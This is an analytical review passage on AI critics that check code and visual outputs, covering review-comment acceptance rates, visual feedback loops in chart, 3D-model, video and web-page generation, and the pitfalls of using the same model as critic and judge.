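Google's *Introducing the Planning Critic for Auto-Approved Plans* (January 2026) reports a 9.5 percent reduction in task failures after a second agent began reviewing Jules's plans. This critic works before Jules writes any code, so the figure does not apply to the critic that checks finished patches. Google does not give the actual failure rates. If the reduction is relative, a failure rate of 30 percent, for example, would fall to about 27 percent.

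*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's reviewer, a model trained to comment on pull requests, which are proposed changes that developers review before adding them to a project. By October 2025 it was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside OpenAI. The designers chose to let it miss some errors in exchange for fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a reviewer that wastes their time. Letting it explore the whole project and run code reduced both missed errors and false alarms.

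Developers changed their code after 52.7 percent of the reviewer's comments. The reviewer commented on 36 percent of pull requests written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and 46 percent of those comments led to a change, compared with 53 percent of its comments on pull requests written by people. The same underlying model wrote and reviewed the Codex code, so the reviewer may share the writer's blind spots. In a separate test on known bugs, the reviewer found a larger share of the bugs in human-written code than in model-written code. The two sets of bugs may have differed in difficulty, so this does not establish that the reviewer overlooks its own kind of mistake.

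### How often developers accept the comments

Reviews by AI are now routine. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a survey of 2,590 developers, 93 percent had seen an AI reviewer comment on pull requests they were reviewing. Reported acceptance rates vary widely. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) covers 278,790 review conversations in 300 open-source projects, where developers adopted 16.6 percent of code suggestions from AI agents and 56.5 percent of those from people. The adopted AI suggestions also came with larger increases in code size and complexity than the adopted human ones.

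Other figures are higher. *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (2026) cites a rate near 40 percent for AutoCommenter, a Google system that checks code against written guidelines. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026) cites research in which 30 to 40 percent of comments from language models were resolved. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (Alenezi, 2026) gives a figure of 73.8 percent for the company Beko.

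These rates are hard to compare because they count different things. Counting only suggested code that was adopted is stricter than counting any code change that follows a comment, and a comment may be marked as resolved without any change at all. Alenezi gives the example of a function that should reject any quantity of zero or less. A reviewer points out that it accepts −3. If the developer merely reformats the line, the review platform may mark the comment as outdated. If the developer then blocks negative numbers, the function rejects −3 but still accepts zero.

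In Alenezi's experiment, a rule that treated outdated comments as resolved wrongly marked the problem as resolved in 72.9 percent of the cases where it remained. Many faults could therefore go unrepaired despite a high resolution rate. The experiment used small artificial programs with invented histories, so the percentage does not carry over to real projects.

Even a perfect count of repairs would not give a reviewer's detection rate, because it would leave out the errors the reviewer never commented on. An ignored comment is also not always a false alarm, since a developer may agree with it but have more urgent work. The figures also come from a setting where a person decides whether to act on a comment. In Jules, the comments go to the agent, which may well act on a false alarm, as Mehta's runs on already fixed bugs suggest.

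Fewer bugs found after release would be more direct evidence that a reviewer works. Trębacz and colleagues say that fewer accepted changes at OpenAI later needed a bug fix, but they give no figures and don't compare the results with similar projects without the reviewer.

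## Ablations where the result has to be looked at: charts, 3D models and video

Tests with an expected output are hard to write when the output is a picture. Code that draws a chart or builds a 3D model can run without errors and still produce the wrong image, and the fault shows only after the system renders the result. The checkerboards in TopOptAgents were such faults.

The repair loop in *VegaChat* (2026), a chart-drawing system, reduced the rate of charts with errors to zero, but a few valid charts still came out empty. An analysis of 500 model outputs in *VisEditBench* (2026), a benchmark of chart edits, found subtler faults in code that ran, such as overlapping labels and misplaced legends.

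Reading the code is not always a good substitute for looking at the result. *Imperfect Visual Verification for Code Edition* (Reux, Acher and colleagues, 2026) studied drawings in TikZ, a language for scientific diagrams. From the code for a drawing of a shark, GPT-4 took the drawing for an abstract landscape and Gemini 3 took it for a seagull.

### One cycle in Procedura

*Procedura* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, August 2026) describes a system that turns a text description of a machine into a program that builds a 3D model of it. The system makes a reference picture from the description, then writes the program one part at a time. After each part, it compiles the program and returns any error message to the model. It also measures whether joined surfaces meet. The critic therefore sees a draft that has already been through an execution loop and some geometric checks.

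In each cycle, the agent first renders the draft from 1 to 20 angles of its choice. The critic is a separate call to the same model, with its own instructions and without the agent's conversation. It receives the reference picture, the new views, a colour key to the parts and the current program. It also receives a record of what it flagged in earlier cycles, so it can check whether a fix worked or an old fault has returned. It returns a list of faults, each with a priority (high, medium or low), the part responsible and a one-sentence direction for the fix.

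The agent may then edit one part, after which the software locks the editing tools until there is a new critique. The software also does not request critiques of out-of-date images. Without this lock, the agent made 15 edits based on 2 critiques. With it, the agent makes about one edit per critique.

The loop ends successfully when the critic lists no high-priority fault and a geometric check finds no visible loose pieces. The agent can also give up if several edits fail to shorten the list, and the number of edits is limited.

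Lin and colleagues follow one model, an armed buggy, through three cycles. The critic made specific complaints, such as that the front winch was 1.25 tyre diameters ahead of the axle, compared with 0.6 to 0.7 in the reference picture. It found four high-priority faults in the first cycle, three in the second and two in the third, and the budget ran out after the third edit. The second edit only closed gaps of less than a millimetre, too small to see in the render, yet the count still fell after it. The critic may have found the gaps in the program, or its count may vary between reviews.

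### A judge from the same model as the critic

Lin and colleagues measured what this loop adds by comparing drafts and finished models of 36 machines. A judge scored each on geometry, appearance and match to the description. The average score rose from 0.800 for the drafts to 0.828 after refinement. Geometry improved most, from 0.762 to 0.799. The match to the description, which is closest to what a silent error would affect, rose only from 0.846 to 0.858.

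The judge did not know which method had produced each 3D model, but it was Gemini 3.7 Flash, which also wrote and criticised the programs. Lin and colleagues give no interval or significance test for the difference. The drafts also lacked the extra edits and the final check for loose pieces, so the comparison measures more than the effect of the critic's judgement.

Results with a second model are another reason for caution. With Gemini in every role, including judge, the system scored 0.828 and a single attempt scored 0.763. When GPT-5.6 Sol ran the whole system, including the critic, and Gemini was still the judge, the system scored 0.797 and a single attempt scored 0.792. GPT-5.6 Sol had less room to improve, but a smaller gain is also what one would expect if a judge gives higher scores to work approved by a critic built on the same model.

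### Four ways to send a video back

*Auto-Director* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, October 2026) describes a system that makes narrated videos on topics such as the rise and fall of the Roman Empire. A planning agent looks up facts and writes a script that gives each scene a narration, a length and a description of the footage it needs. A second agent divides the available footage into shots and captions them. An editing agent then chooses a clip for each scene, crops it and assembles the video.

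The critic looks at sampled frames from each scene and scores content and appearance, each from 1 to 5. If both scores are at least 4, the scene passes and the system does not change it. Otherwise, the critic assigns the fault to exactly one of four signals.

| Signal | Fault | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | The clip is wrong, but the library has a better one | Search again with a refined description |
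| Script | No suitable footage exists | The planning agent rewrites the narration and the description |
| Layout | The frame is cluttered or cuts off the subject | The editing agent changes the crop or the arrangement |
| Timing | A cut is abrupt or a scene has the wrong length | The system adjusts durations or transitions |

The loop stops when every scene passes or after three rounds. The script signal is unusual because it changes the specification to suit the available material. This may often be necessary, since the benchmark's footage covers only 58 percent of the required content on average. But the critic compares the video with the script, not the user's topic. A script based on a misunderstanding of the topic could pass, and a rewrite could take it further from what the user wanted.

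Without the critic, scores fell on all five qualities that Chen and colleagues measured over 100 topics. A multimodal model, which they do not name, scored the videos. The average fell from 4.19 to 3.79 out of 5. Factual accuracy fell most, from 4.34 to 3.82. It is the most useful of the five for assessing silent errors, because the model compared the footage with a professionally written script that the video system did not have. Five people also scored 20 of the videos, and their scores correlated fairly well with the model's (r = 0.73).

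The experiment does not measure the value of the routing itself. Measuring that would require a version in which the critic rejects a scene without naming the fault and the system makes the scene again.

### A critic that only asks again

Reux and colleagues gave models 100 requested changes to TikZ drawings, with three runs per request and up to five rounds. Eight people rated the results. As a control, one critic ignored the drawing and always returned the same message, "The customization is not applied, please apply it."

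When Qwen3-VL-30B, a weak generator, made the 100 drawings, 20 to 24 were perfect at first. The number reached 33 to 36 with critiques from Gemini 3 Flash and roughly 28 to 30 with the fixed message, so asking again may account for about half of the gain. Qwen's critiques of its own drawings did no better than the fixed message.

Gemini 3 Flash got about 75 drawings right at first, and the fixed message lowered that number because it also sent back every drawing that was already right. Gemini's own visual critiques added only two perfect drawings. A program that gave no advice did best, with up to 85 drawings right. It scored each drawing by its similarity to versions that people had already marked as perfect, so the loop usually stopped at the right time. Those versions wouldn't be available in ordinary use, but the result suggests that an accurate verdict helps a strong generator more than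 advice does.

A detailed diagnosis also helps only if some agent can act on it. *ValueGround* (Wang, Leiter and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that illustrates opposite answers to a survey question with two nearly identical images. Its critic can accept a pair, request new edits, request a new base image or send the work back to the planner. In a simpler version with no editing agent, where a rejection led to new images, adding the critic lowered the average score from 0.733 to 0.714 with GPT models and raised it from 0.698 to 0.727 with Gemini models. With both the critic and an agent that could edit a shared base image, the scores were 0.849 and 0.864. Wang and colleagues did not test the editing agent without the critic, so much of this gain may come from the editing. The two language models that acted as critics also served as the judges.

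### Error repair with and without visual feedback

The comparison most relevant to execution loops keeps error repair in both versions and adds visual feedback to one. *MatPlotAgent* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) was an early paper to make this comparison for charts. Its system expands the request into detailed instructions, writes the code and tries up to three times to repair errors. A vision model then looks at the chart and suggests changes.

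In *Coding with Eyes*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison for desktop applications. Their system, VF-Coder, has an agent that opens the finished program, clicks through it and reports faults from what it sees on the screen. The version without this agent could still run commands and read error messages.

| System and generator | Measure | One attempt | Error repair | Error repair and visual feedback |
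|---|---|---|---|---|
| MatPlotAgent, GPT-4 | Average score out of 100, for 100 charts | 48.9 | 53.4 | 61.2 |
| MatPlotAgent, GPT-3.5 | Average score out of 100, for 100 charts | 38.0 | 41.6 | 47.5 |
| VF-Coder, Gemini 3 Flash | Share of 984 applications that pass every check | 21.7% | 24.8% | 28.3% |

Visual feedback added more than error repair in all three rows. In the MatPlotAgent experiment, though, GPT-4V was both the critic and the scorer. Only the scorer saw the correct chart, and its scores correlated well with people's, but the critic and scorer could still share biases. Yang and colleagues also tried Gemini Pro Vision as the critic, with GPT-4V still scoring. With that critic, the full system reached 56.7 with GPT-4 and 43.5 with GPT-3.5. The gain over error repair alone was less than half what it had been with GPT-4V as the critic. Gemini may have been a worse critic, or some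 of the original gain may have come from using one model in both roles.

The VF-Coder result avoids this problem because its scoring relied on scripts that operate each application and on a small image-comparison model trained for the purpose. Repairing execution errors cut the number of applications that failed to start from about 248 to 32, but only about 31 more passed every check, so most of the repaired applications started but still had faults. Adding visual feedback led to about 34 more successes. Most of these came from finding faults on the screen, and only about six came from also showing the screenshot to the agent that fixed the code.

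Clicking through a program can reveal faults that a single image would not, so vision accounts for only part of the gain. Some of the detailed scores in this ablation are identical to those of Cursor, a competing system, which suggests a copying error in one of the tables. The overall success rates don't have this problem.

Later work on charts found similar results. In *PlotGen* (2025), removing visual feedback lowered performance by 10 to 15 percent, while removing feedback on titles and labels lowered it by 5 to 7 percent. In *VisEditBench*, removing refinement reduced the pass rate from 68.0 to 59.9 percent, and generating only one candidate reduced it to 61.9 percent, so extra candidates helped nearly as much as refinement.

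Execution results remain useful too. In *IChart2Code* (2026), one round of feedback based on running an interactive chart did better than one round of self-criticism in all 28 comparisons. When the researchers replaced the feedback method's structured repair instructions with unstructured ones, five of the seven measures fell to their lowest level in the ablation.

In *Vision-Guided Iterative Refinement for Frontend Code Generation*, Sansford, Law and colleagues (2026) tested web page revision with and without a critique on 600 real requests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 criticised a screenshot of each page, and the model that had written the page used the critique to revise the code. With a 14-billion-parameter generator, the average score rose by 6.2 percent after one round and 8.7 percent after three. When the generator revised its page without a critique, the score rose by only 1.5 percent. The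 critic was a much stronger model than the generator, but Sonnet also improved its own pages by 4.9 percent in one round.

Sansford and colleagues also report a gain of 17.8 percent for the smaller generator, but the same judge chose the best version of each page and measured the gain, so the figure partly reflects scores that were high by chance. The judge, a vision model, agreed with people's preferences on 69.5 percent of 200 pairs of pages. When Sonnet revised its own work, the original page scored higher than every revision on 14 percent of tasks.

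Few experiments report that last figure. Most give average scores, which can rise because a few wrong results became right or because many acceptable ones became slightly better looking, and they omit the detection, repair and breakage rates that would distinguish the two. The best evidence that visual critics recover silent errors comes from experiments that counted successes, as Reux and colleagues and Liu and colleagues did. In those experiments, the gains ranged from a few to about fifteen results in a hundred.

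### What vision models miss

Vision models tend to approve too much, like the models that judged C programs in the laboratory tests. When Gemini 3 Flash checked its own TikZ drawings using both the code and the image, it accepted 95 percent of the perfect ones, but 29 percent of the drawings it accepted were imperfect, some only slightly. When Qwen checked its own work, about 70 percent of what it accepted was imperfect.

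Seeing the image did not always help the critic. On Gemini's drawings, a critic that read only the code did about as well as one that saw only the images (F1 of 0.80 and 0.79), but on Qwen's drawings the image-only critic did better (0.78, compared with 0.68). A critic that could write programs to examine details of the image did no better than the simple critic. Even correct criticism sometimes failed because it was vague or covered only some of the faults, and Qwen often responded with changes that made no visible difference.

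Some faults in 3D models are also invisible from every camera angle. Lin and colleagues note that two parts may look joined when they only touch, and the printed object would then fall apart. Procedura therefore checks whether parts are joined by calculation. But a calculation based on volume would have missed a loose panel in one earlier model, because the panel was 70 percent as long as the whole object but had only 1.9 percent of its volume. Faults inside a closed shape are even harder to detect, and Lin and colleagues suggest giving the critic cross-sections or direct measurements.

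Other systems for computer-aided design combine the two. *CADSmith* (2026) describes an inner loop for execution errors and an outer loop that uses measured dimensions and volumes, plus a judge that runs on a different model from the generator. De Curtò, Guillén and de Zarzà (2026), in *Foundation Models for Automatic CAD Generation*, compared measurements alone with measurements plus a vision critic on 97 mechanical parts. The four best models' overall scores fell by about 0.04 with the vision critic, but the scoring formula had changed to give the critic's own rating a fifth of the weight. Without that rating, the scores are 0.91 to 0.93, slightly above the 0.89 for measurements alone. The researchers also changed the image renderer, so even this small gain is uncertain.

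In the same study, the critic rated one model, INTELLECT-3, highly, although only 29 percent of its designs produced a usable shape. De Curtò and colleagues take this as a sign that a design can look right and still be invalid. But a design that produces no shape cannot be rendered, so the ratings may cover only the designs that worked.

Wrong data values are perhaps the hardest faults to see. In a bar chart of the shop's spending, a bar that stopped at 75 instead of 150 would still look believable. *PlotGen* therefore uses a separate agent to check the plotted numbers against the data.
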